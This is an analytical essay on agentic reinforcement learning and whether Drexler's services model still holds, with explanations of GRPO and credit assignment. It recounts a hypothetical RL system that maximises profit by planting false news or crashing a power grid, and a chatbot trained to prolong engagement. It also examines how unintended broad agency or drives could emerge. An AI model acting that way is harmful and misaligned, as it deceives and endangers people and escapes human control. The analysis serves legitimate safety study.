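# Agentic reinforcement learning and the premise that AI services are not agents

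## Services, agents and the training of language models

Agentic reinforcement learning trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having them attempt whole tasks with software tools and strengthening whatever led to good results. AI companies have used it since 2024 to produce models that write software, search the web and operate computers over many steps. Eric Drexler (2019) had earlier argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that general AI could take the form of a growing collection of services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. In his account, agents are one class of product among many, and a broad agent appears only if someone assembles one. Companies now train individual models to plan, act and persist at tasks, so it is no longer obvious that agents come from such assembly.

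### A translator and a coding model

Drexler's favourite example of a service is machine translation. The system takes text in one language and produces text in another, and the task is then finished. The system might know a great deal, since some chemistry helps it translate a chemistry book and a good model of human motives helps it translate a novel, but it uses all that knowledge for the translation. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk with the same title as the report, Drexler described such a system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. He did not think it was an agent, even if its knowledge of the world were superhuman.

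OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the announcement of its coding agent, includes a sample job from astropy, a Python library for astronomers. One function in the library reports which inputs of a mathematical model affect which outputs. It gives correct answers for simple combinations of models but wrong ones when one combination is nested inside another. Codex's instructions are to fix this by editing and testing files, and only a full solution counts. Codex can read the code, change it, run the tests, and use a failure message to guide another attempt. Nobody has specified in advance which files it should open or how many rounds of testing it should need. It stops when its own output indicates that the work is finished, and it leaves the changes for a person to review.

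In May 2025 such a job took Codex between one and thirty minutes. An hour was still unusual some months later. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a later model as able to work for days on ambiguous engineering problems.

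LessWrong, a discussion forum, briefly defines Drexler's term "AI service" as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The client can be a person or another program. The translator easily fits this definition, and the coding model seems to fit too, since a client asked for one repair and the run had limits and ended. So a service can also be an agent. Drexler never treated the two as opposites, and he said in the talk that many services are agents, with self-driving cars as his first example. LessWrong contrasts a service with a general AI agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

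Drexler and Anthropic both acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Drexler's working definition was a system best thought of as directed toward goals, which does some kind of planning and interacts with the world. Anthropic's study of Claude Code used a much looser definition, under which any AI system with tools that let it take actions is an agent. The older usage from reinforcement learning is looser still. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains an agent in this sense as a function that takes in an observation and returns an action, which would include a thermostat. Drexler's definition is the useful one here, because his claim about where agents come from would be trivial if thermostats counted. By his definition, the translator is not an agent, and the coding model at least looks like one.

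### The parts of a working system

The phrase "the coding model" is imprecise, because a language model cannot run a test. Hugging Face describes the model as taking in text and producing text, with no memory between calls and no loop. It can write a request to run the tests, but then it stops, and something else has to carry out the request and send back the result. The model in this narrow sense is the component model, the trained part that a service or a larger system calls.

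The scaffold is an ordinary program around the model that supplies its prompts, runs its tool calls, sets limits and ends the run. OpenAI published the standing instructions that Codex's scaffold passes to the model with every job. These instructions require the model to wait for all terminal commands to finish, commit its changes to the repository, and run any checks listed in the project's own guidance files. The limits can be crude, such as the maximum number of iterations that Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes as common. At launch, Codex also had no internet access while it worked.

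Hugging Face separates the scaffold (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) from the "harness" (the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls), and says that practitioners do not agree on either word. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, treats the two as synonyms. This is simpler, and the distinction does not matter for Drexler's claim. The guide also points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the scaffold together, so a good score does not show which of them was responsible.

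The composition layer, above the single model and its scaffold, is where engineers join models, tools and scaffolds into a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, distinguishes OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Composition can be very simple. In one example from *Building effective agents*, one call to a model writes marketing copy and the next call translates it.

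If the services model is right, agents arise at the composition layer, where an engineer combines parts that are not themselves agents. Models now do some of this work. In a pattern that Anthropic calls "orchestrator-workers", one model breaks a job into pieces, hands them to other models and combines the results. The company describes Claude Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate hundreds of such subordinate agents, or even more than a thousand. This does not refute Drexler's account, since his report already allowed for services that coordinate other services, but a human engineer no longer always assembles the services.

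### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages, the first and usually the largest of which is pretraining. The model is a network of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. Developers run an enormous body of text through it and adjust the weights to improve its predictions of the text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has learned a great deal about the world and about how people write, but its basic skill is continuing a text, so it may well follow a bug report with a second bug report.

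Fine-tuning comes next. Developers show the model requests paired with good responses and adjust its weights toward responses of that kind. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, that such examples are hard to get in quantity. The examples also have to exist before training, so at this stage the model is mostly imitating.

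Reinforcement learning does not require example answers. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people's preferences between answers, which developers used to make early chatbots polite and helpful. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check. The safety report says that since the start of 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation when the model is used, while earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger.

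In reinforcement learning, a system's policy determines how likely it is to take each possible next action in any situation. A reward is the score that the training program uses to adjust the system's weights. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the instruction, reasoning, tool calls and results.

The terms "policy", "reward" and "trajectory" can each be misunderstood. A language model's policy is only partly in its weights. The scaffold also shapes behaviour, and Hugging Face stresses that one model can act very differently with different prompts and tools. Reward belongs to training, and Drexler pointed out in 2019 that a trained system exercises its skills without receiving any. A trajectory is also different from an outcome. In an example from Anthropic's guide to testing, a flight-booking agent's record ends with a message that the flight is booked, but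 the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A training program that scores the message will reinforce something different from one that checks the database.

Agentic reinforcement learning changed the length of what gets scored. Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier practice as a single-step decision problem, in which a prompt arrives, the model gives one response, and the episode ends. In the newer practice, the model acts many times within an episode. Some actions gather information, some change the files or web pages it is working on, and what it sees next depends on what it just did. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes the shift as a change in the training objective, from the immediate reward for a response to the accumulated reward of the whole trajectory. For example, a coding model might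 spend its first ten steps finding out how to reproduce a fault, which fixes nothing by itself. Training can still reinforce those steps if they make a working repair more likely.

Codex is a product of this kind of training. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, in a variety of environments, to produce a model that can run tests repeatedly until they pass. The model could not run the tests a second time without the scaffold, but its tendency to change the code and request another run is in the weights, which OpenAI trained before any customer wrote a prompt.

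### The question

Drexler's premise now needs a more exact test than it did in 2019. If a company has already trained each component model to carry out tasks with many steps, do agents still appear only where someone assembles them? This combines three separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

One question is where the planning happens. Suppose two repair services both fix the astropy fault. In the first, an engineer has written the sequence of steps into the program: find the relevant file, propose a change, run the tests, report. The model fills in each step, and the plan would remain in the code if the engineer swapped in a different model. Anthropic's guide for developers calls systems like this "workflows". In the second service, the program does little more than pass messages back and forth, and the model generates the sequence of steps as it goes. The guide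 calls systems of this kind "agents" and says they are typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Such a program is too short to contain a plan for repairing astropy. Engineers can read the scaffold, so this is the easiest of the three questions to answer.

It is much harder to tell whether the component has goals of its own. A model that reruns tests until they pass might be choosing each step for its expected result, or it might have a learned habit of testing after every edit. The two would look alike on an ordinary job. Even if the model does pursue a goal, that goal could come from the user's instruction and disappear when the run ends. The safety report's definition of AI agents tends toward this view, describing them as designed by developers to pursue goals, which users often specify. A goal that a model carried from one job to the next, whatever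 the instruction, would be far more troubling for the services model.

Some of Claude Code's behaviour looks reassuring on this point. Anthropic found that it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that when it stops on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. We would hope to see this from a system working toward the user's goal, but Anthropic also trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so the pauses may show only that this training worked.

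In the services model, agency is a choice that somebody makes for a purpose. OpenAI clearly made such a choice with Codex. It picked the tasks, set the rewards and announced the result. A firm that rents a model with similar training to translate its contracts has made no such choice, but it gets a component with the same dispositions. How far the firm's scaffold can keep those dispositions from affecting the service's behaviour is an empirical question. Agency may also emerge without anyone choosing it. Drexler's report itself calls the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour "a real concern".

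The premise then depends heavily on what "assembles" means. If a training run counts as assembly, the premise is almost certain to hold, because some company always chooses to do the training. But it is then weaker than the premise Drexler's readers took away, because the company makes that choice before anyone designs a particular service, and every service built on the model inherits it. If only joining components together counts, the premise implies that the components are not agents until someone joins them, which evidence about trained models can show to be false.

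## What the services model claimed about agency and reinforcement learning

Drexler's services model always allowed for agents, as "a class of service-providing products", but people often summarise it as the view that AI services are not agents. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, wrote that services "would just sit around algorithmically mapping inputs to outputs in a specific domain". If that were the whole view, a coding model that plans its own repairs would refute it.

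Drexler was arguing against the need for a single system that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about in *Superintelligence* (2014). Drexler thought general AI didn't require such a system, because developing new services could itself be a service. He saw no problem with task agents such as self-driving cars, but he did with broad agents that have goals across many domains and no end date.

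Drexler was even willing to treat every service as a rational agent in the formal sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions must be maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Drexler pointed out that this implies little, because even a system that does nothing meets the conditions, as does one that acts only once, since a single choice cannot conflict with another. We therefore learn little from calling a service an agent unless we also know how far its goals reach. LessWrong's entry on AI services, which Kaj Sotala (2020) edited, also counts episodic reinforcement-learning agents as services. Each attempt by such an agent has a definite end, as Codex's repair jobs do.

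### Training on open-ended tasks

Drexler knew that many researchers saw a conflict between his model and the way they hoped to reach general intelligence. By 2018 some of them were building agents with what they called curiosity and imagination. These agents looked for new experiences and planned inside a learned model of their surroundings. Drexler accepted that AI might need this kind of training to become general, but he denied that human-like skills would bring human-like goals. He thought a system could learn an unlimited range of bounded tasks without acquiring anything like a person's life goals. In his view, people expect otherwise because skills and drives evolved together in animals.

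As a fallback, he suggested that if open-ended training did produce an opaque and troublesome agent, developers could use its abilities to build compact systems that could still learn but lacked the dangerous knowledge and goals. He thought extracting skills from a trained system might be easier than learning them from scratch. He may be right, but by proposing this fallback he concedes that the training could produce such an agent.

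Drexler had argued that a system can have skills without drives. In his review, Alexander asked whether agents might still be easier to train than services, a question Drexler's argument does not settle. He imagined AIs learning in simulated worlds, much as the program AlphaGo learned Go by playing against itself. If agents were easier to train, they might arrive early, either because designers saw no problem with them or because designers did not realise what they had made.

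Drexler also thought reinforcement learning could do harm. His worst example is a system with full access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system could bet that a company's shares will fall, then plant false news or crash a power grid to bring the price down. In this example, one developer gives a single system a goal with no upper limit and a great deal of access, rather than assembling an agent out of services. Drexler also worried about a milder case that already existed, the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included keeping people in conversation for as long as possible.

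Drexler expected reinforcement learning to supply many of the skills of ordinary AI services, and his confidence in those services did not depend on excluding it. He expected their safety to come mainly from their tasks, which have limits, unlike a task such as "make as much money as possible".

### The premise as five claims

The premise that agents appear only where someone assembles them rests on several claims, which Drexler spread over many short sections. In a form that evidence can bear on, they are:

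1. Practical tasks are naturally limited in scope and duration, or developers can easily make them so. This includes the work of running other services, such as consulting users, supplying resources and monitoring quality.
2. Optimising a system for a limited task suppresses planning about anything else, as long as the objective puts a cost on resources and side effects.
3. Reward shapes a system's behaviour during training without becoming the system's aim.
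4. Developers do best to build broad ability by combining focused parts.
5. Broad agency therefore appears only if someone builds it on purpose or if it emerges from the interaction of many services.

The "therefore" is a reconstruction of an argument by elimination. A component might become a broad agent because its tasks never end, because training leaves it with spare capacity to make its own plans, because it comes to pursue reward, or because its developers put every ability into one system. Drexler had a reason to discount each possibility. That leaves the people who build systems and the interactions between services.

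A gap in its list of possibilities weakens this argument by elimination. A model that learns to predict human writing also learns how people pursue goals, and can reproduce that pattern. This would have been easy to miss in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early language model. Drexler added the possibility in later work.

Drexler recalled a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that even a narrow goal such as playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler answered that such sweeping subgoals are useful only when the final goal has indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system only has to translate the sentence it is given, so acquiring resources would be wasted effort. This argument is convincing for translation but less so for a job such as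 keeping a company's servers running for a year, which has an end date but gives a system plenty of reason to secure resources before then. Drexler himself said that it was an open question how many tasks resemble translation.

Drexler offered the model both as a description of AI development and as advice about it, so the five claims are not only predictions. If companies train one general system and sell it for every purpose, they have departed from his description, but his advice to combine focused parts could still be good. The mere existence of a broad agent would not refute him either, because he thought someone would probably build one unless others actively prevented it. The damaging evidence would be an AI system that acquired broad goals even though its developer wanted only good performance on limited tasks.

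### The review after four years

After seeing GPT-4, a far more capable successor to GPT-2, Drexler (2023) reviewed his report section by section in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He concluded that its abstract picture still fitted well, even though language models were unlike anything he had anticipated.

He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He replied that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one general model to a particular role by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts. That is true, but the system's narrow focus then comes from how it is adapted. In the 2019 account, an efficient translation system could not plan a vehicle's route, because it would leave out abilities that its task did not need. A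 general model with a translation prompt still has its other abilities, and another customer can use them by writing a different prompt.

Drexler argued in 2019 that packing general ability into one agent would add complexity for no gain. He later wrote that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)", since they showed how one system could have very broad abilities. He also thought that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had believed, and that developers would probably build them despite what he saw as their low value.

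Drexler still did not think that language models had goals. In his February 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model*, he had accepted a description of pure language models as "thoroughly non-agentic". But he thought they could simulate a wide range of characters, and that a model playing an agent in a setting where it can act is, for practical purposes, an agent. He called this "far from reassuring", because a model able to play many human characters could attempt the worst things those characters might do.

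Drexler was more hopeful about reinforcement learning. In 2019 it seemed plausible that general competence would require long experience of acting in real or simulated worlds. Language models had since acquired broad knowledge from text with little or no such experience. Reinforcement learning could then be a modest addition, and Drexler said that incremental learning on particular tasks seemed "less hazardous than acquiring general knowledge and skills through extensive, general RL". He added that systems trained by reinforcement learning remained specialised in their practical uses.

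Agentic reinforcement learning is hard to place in this comparison. It partly resembles the safer case, since the model's general knowledge comes largely from pretraining and each task is a particular job with a result to check. But a developer trains one set of weights on many such jobs in a variety of environments, so the training as a whole is broad. Although the jobs may involve different software and faults, in all of them the model has to work out a next step, try it, and recover when it fails. Such training seems likely to strengthen these general habits.

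Reinforcement learning is no longer obviously a modest addition, since a growing share of progress now comes after pretraining. Drexler gave no threshold for "extensive" and no measure of hazard, so his comparison cannot be used to determine whether or when training became dangerous. The comparison was reassuring in 2023 mainly because developers seemed able to get general ability without much general reinforcement learning. They have since chosen to do more of it because it produces models better at long tasks.

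### Responsive agency and the resource frame

Drexler's later writing makes a more general case about why AI systems differ from animals. Keith Henson (2025) forwarded an early version, titled *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, to a mailing list on 21 November 2025. Two months later Drexler substantially revised the essay and gave it a less sweeping title, *The Resource Frame* (2026). The revised version explicitly states that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways.

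In the essay, the "creature frame" is the habit of expecting any intelligent system to act like an organism, with goals of its own and an urge to survive. Drexler prefers the "resource frame", which treats intelligence as a pool of abilities that people can shape, combine and direct. He argues that evolution and AI developers select for different things. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an animal that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, so self-preservation underlies all of an organism's other abilities. AI developers select weights, architectures and training methods for how well they perform tasks, not for the system's own survival.

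Drexler concludes that current AI systems have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence to a task when someone gives them a prompt or a role. By default, they lack a foundational drive that organises everything else in the system, as survival and reproduction do in animals. He contrasts this with "contingent agency", which arises from particular conditions and design choices. In a note he lists several routes to it: reinforcement learning with interaction in an environment, training on human goal-directed behaviour, designs that maintain goals persistently, and profit maximisation by AI or corporate entities.

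This distinction matters to Drexler because developers and governments can counter contingent agency by changing the training, restricting the architecture or making rules, whereas a foundational drive would be much harder to counter. Contingent agency could still be common, however. If the leading companies all use reinforcement learning on interactive tasks, one of Drexler's own conditions for it holds across the industry. His remedy would still be available, but companies would have to change a method that makes their products more useful.

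He does not think that reinforcement learning gives a system a lasting desire to do its task. A system trained to win a game, he writes, has not been trained "to 'want' to play frequently, or at all". This is a good point about behaviour between games. A coding model does nothing between jobs, and a high score in training gives it no obvious reason to go looking for broken software. The point applies much less to behaviour during a game, where the same training may well have taught the system to steer toward winning and overcome obstacles. Responsive agency is compatible with very determined behaviour once a task has begun. This concession matters more now that a task can last for days than it did when a task was one sentence to translate.

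Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, since people select for both usefulness and pleasing behaviour. The comparison only partly supports his view, because breeders also selected sheepdogs for usefulness and got animals with a strong urge to herd. Drexler could answer that dogs inherited their drives from wolves and AI systems have no such ancestor. However, he grants that language models have something close to one, because their training text comes from people who want to survive and seek power and resources. He calls this the mimicry channel, and he thinks the patterns a model picks up through it depend on context and are easier to modify than a foundational drive.

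In 2019 Drexler expected strong optimisation to remove abilities that a task did not need. In the 2026 essay he describes an organisation in which AI systems propose and assess plans, people decide among them, and other AI systems carry them out. He limits the authority and resources of the systems that act, but not their capability, and wants them to be as intelligent as possible. This suits general models better than the earlier account did. It also makes safety depend more on the composition layer, where someone has to set and enforce the limits.

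Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on his essays, that "agentic" workflows organise task-focused behaviour. This description fits a program with fixed steps better than it fits a coding model that chooses its own steps.

Drexler closes his case by arguing that his opponents bear the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI system will develop dangerous autonomous agency, while he needs to show only that some designs remain bounded and steerable. This correctly answers anyone who thinks that intelligence must lead to rebellion, but it doesn't settle much about the models that companies sell, since a safe design could exist without anyone using it. A critic could also justify concern with the more modest claim that current training methods usually produce some troubling form of goal pursuit. Drexler himself makes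 a general claim, that foundational survival drives do not emerge by default from current AI development, and to support it he needs evidence about current systems, not just one example of a safe design.

### Agency that nobody designed

In 2019 Drexler left open how developers could keep linked services from developing unintended agent-like behaviour, and he wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". He asked for research on designing stable and transparent systems and on the characteristics of systems that could start to behave like agents. He thought people might well build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, and that these would be especially difficult to deal with.

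Drexler's concern here was with services in combination. A single model that picks up agent-like habits while training on long tasks does not quite fit either half of his conclusion about where broad agency comes from. Its developer may have wanted only better software repairs, not a broad agent, and the habits did not come from interactions between services. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler acknowledges that reinforcement learning can lead to contingent agency, but he does not say how much training, or on what tasks, would turn a task-focused component into something broader.

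## How reinforcement learning on multi-step tool use works

According to *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), developers first got language models to use tools, from about 2022, by prompting them to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, without changing their weights. They then fine-tuned models on recorded examples of good tool use. This made models faster and more reliable, but fixed examples gave them little practice at recovering from errors. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, because the model makes its own errors during training and sometimes recovers from them.

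### One step or many

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made in sequence. Zhang and colleagues write it with seven symbols:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world, such as the contents of every file in a project.
- $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations, meaning what the model gets to see.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions it can take.
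- $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward function.
- $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Most of this is unnecessary when training scores a single answer. The only state is the prompt, the action $a$ is the entire response, and the episode then ends, so $T = 1$ and there is nothing to discount. Training tries to raise

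$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(a)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy those weights produce, and $r(a)$ for the score of a response $a$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the responses the policy would give.

In agentic reinforcement learning, the world is in some state $s_t$ at step $t$. The model gets an observation $o_t$ of that state and takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. An action can be ordinary text, which changes nothing outside the model, or a tool call, which fetches information or alters something. The quantity to raise is now

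$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\,R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})\,\big]$$

where the average is over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy would produce and $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$. That reward can be a score for completing the task, a smaller score for progress along the way, or zero, and in practice it is zero at most steps.

This is the formal definition of agentic reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues call the problem partially observed because the observation $o_t$ shows only part of the state $s_t$. In the astropy job, the fault is in the library from the start, but the model cannot see it until it opens the right file. When training scores a single answer, the model has nothing to look up.

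*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats each action as the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), often from a vocabulary of more than 50,000. Even a short answer then involves hundreds of choices, so it is a little misleading to say that single-answer training has only one step. It still differs from agentic training, because the model writes everything after the prompt. In agentic training, tools keep adding text that the model often could not have predicted, and it has to choose its next action in light of that text.

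Zhang and colleagues also define agentic reinforcement learning in words, as a paradigm in which the training "endows" models with capabilities such as planning and memory. This definition assumes the training succeeds. The formula covers only what the training program scores, so a developer could follow it exactly and still get a model that plans badly.

### One round of training

A round begins with tasks that a program can check. *GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on their language model of that name, describes making such tasks from real bug reports and feature requests, together with the changes that programmers had made in response. An automatic pipeline installed each project and identified tests that fail before the change and pass after it, which show whether an attempt fixed the fault, and tests that pass both times, which show whether it broke anything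 else. The pipeline produced more than 10,000 such environments in nine programming languages.

Each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can't damage anything outside it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model in virtual machines that can each run a full development environment with a browser. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), one cluster manages hundreds of thousands of these machines, and all their internet traffic passes through a filter.

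The model then attempts each task several times. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. One might start by reproducing the astropy fault, while another immediately edits the wrong file. In a computer-use experiment in *RLAnything* (2026), one round had eight attempts at each of 12 tasks, with up to 30 steps per attempt, for a total of 96 attempts and up to 2,880 steps.

A program grades the results, which it can do by running tests on a code repair or comparing an answer with the known one. For open-ended work, developers often use another language model as the grader. Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a sandbox crash. GLM-5's developers record why each attempt failed and discard those that failed because of the environment.

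Finally, the training program adjusts the weights, and the next round starts with a slightly different model. In practice the rounds overlap, because chips would otherwise sit idle while a few very long attempts finished. Cursor even loads new weights in the middle of an attempt, so several versions of the model may produce a single trajectory.

### Scoring attempts against each other

The training program still has to turn scores into changes in the weights. A score of 1 means little unless we know how hard the task was. An older method, proximal policy optimization, handles this by training a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the second network. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

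$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result $\hat{A}_i$ is the attempt's advantage.

Suppose the model tries the astropy repair four times and only the first attempt passes the tests, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure, which average 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. The success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The same arithmetic gives the following for other groups of four:

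| Successes out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

Training reinforces a success most strongly when the other attempts fail. When all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from the task (the formula would divide zero by zero, and training programs treat the result as zero). The method therefore needs tasks that the model only sometimes completes. When GLM-5's developers made search questions, they discarded any that a model without tools answered correctly even once in eight tries, and any that an early search agent could solve in a few steps. As a model improves, it stops learning from its old tasks. Cursor responded by sampling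 harder tasks more often in the later stages of training, using the number of turns and the amount of reasoning in past attempts as signs of difficulty. The need for harder tasks gives developers a reason to keep lengthening them, whatever they think about agents.

To apply an advantage, the training program compares each token's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. A positive advantage pushes the probability up and a negative one pushes it down. GRPO limits how far a single update can go, so a new habit builds up over many small changes. In the reasoning stage of GLM-5's training, the upward push stopped once a token had become 28% more likely, and the downward push stopped once it had become 20% less likely. A token with a 10% chance could thus rise to about 12.8% before the push ended.

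Some systems don't divide by the standard deviation. If all four repairs pass but one loses a hundredth of a point for untidy code, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. Dividing gives the untidy repair an advantage of −1.73, the same as a complete failure would get beside three successes. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives this sort of distortion as the reason for omitting the division. GLM-5's agentic stage also uses the plain difference from the mean, which gives +0.75 and −0.25 in the astropy example.

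Cursor also dropped the part of the original formula that averages over the tokens in each attempt. This averaging penalizes each token of a long failed attempt less than each token of a short one.

### Which steps get the credit

*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* explains that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose that in the successful astropy attempt, the model wrote a plan, ran a useless search, and then found and fixed the fault. The plan, the search and the fix all get +1.73. If in one of the failed attempts the model diagnosed the fault correctly but then mistyped a variable name, the diagnosis still gets −0.58, like the rest of that attempt.

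When GLM-5's developers compute the update, they use only the tokens that the model generated and ignore the text that the tools returned. File contents and error messages stay in the record and affect the model's later choices, but training does not make the model more likely to write such text itself. Without this rule, training would reward the model for words it did not generate.

When an attempt grows longer than the amount of text Cursor's model can take in at once, the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to these summaries too. Summaries that leave out something crucial tend to come before failures, so training makes the model less likely to write them.

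This crude rule works because the effects of chance average out over many attempts. Suppose half of all attempts at a certain kind of repair start by reproducing the fault, and 40% of those succeed, compared with 20% of the others. The overall success rate is 30%. If the groups are large and the training program uses the plain difference from the mean, the tokens that reproduce the fault get an average push of +0.10, while attempts that skip this step get −0.10. Training therefore favors reproducing the fault, even though no one specified that this step is useful. A pointless search that is equally common in successes and failures gets an average push of zero.

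However, averaging cannot separate the effects of steps that usually occur together. If the attempts that reproduce the fault also tend to begin with a written plan, the plan gets credit whether or not it helped. In this sense, outcome rewards reinforce whole strategies. The developer picks the tasks and the final check, and the model learns whatever ways of working tended to pass. Two models with equal scores might have learned quite different ways of working.

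Working out which steps deserve credit is known as the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. With outcome rewards alone, a round as large as the one in *RLAnything* would produce 96 scores for as many as 2,880 steps. Zhang and colleagues describe the problem for long chains of tool calls as "largely unsolved". *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) reports that most methods still rely heavily on outcome rewards, and that this makes it harder for models to learn to correct errors mid-task. Some developers therefore add rewards for individual steps.

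### OpenAI's first two agents

OpenAI released two early products of this kind of training at the start of 2025 and disclosed fairly little about how it made either. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced a model that operates a computer by looking at a screenshot, reasoning about what to do, using a virtual mouse or keyboard, and looking at the screen again. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for the product built on this model, describes two parts of the training. Supervised learning, on data that included demonstrations by human trainers, taught the model to read screens and click accurately. Reinforcement learning then added reasoning, error correction and the ability to adapt to unexpected events.

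The model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a full computer. The previous best was 22.0%, and people completed 72.4%. On WebArena, a set of imitation websites, the model completed 58.1%. The best earlier system that also worked through the screen scored 36.2%, but one built for web browsing scored 57.1%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the earlier systems used other models. The system card does not describe the tasks used for reinforcement learning, how OpenAI scored them, or the update rule. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning with the error correction, but we don't know what evidence it has for this.

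Training on many websites had not yet taught the model to use any website it might encounter. OpenAI notes that it struggled with interfaces it had rarely seen in training and relied on a lot of trial and error. It succeeded in only four of ten attempts at a formatting task in an unfamiliar text editor.

Deep research, which followed in February, searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. OpenAI disclosed more about how it trained this system. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that the company built new sets of browsing tasks for the training. Some tasks had a single correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric. The model worked with a browser and a Python sandbox, and a second model graded its responses, reasoning before it gave each grade. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes the training as "end-to-end"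 and says that the model learned from it to plan a multi-step search and to backtrack when necessary.

So the reward probably depended on the final report, and the model probably worked out its own search strategies. But OpenAI doesn't say whether intermediate steps also earned rewards or which update rule it used. It says only that it used the same methods as for o1, its first reasoning model.

The published gains are large but hard to interpret. Deep research answered 26.6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, while o1 answered 9.1%. But deep research could browse the web and run Python during the test, and it was built on an early version of o3, a newer model than o1. On GAIA, a set of practical questions that often require web searches, it scored 67.4% on a single try, compared with a previous best of 63.6%. This gain is much smaller, perhaps because the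 earlier top systems also had tools.

### Two published recipes

Developers published much fuller accounts in 2026. GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, for agentic work, and for general qualities such as accuracy and tone. A final stage restored skills the model had partly lost along the way. The agentic stage used the software environments described above, together with command-line tasks and difficult web searches. The developers ran tests to check software repairs and compared search answers with known answers.

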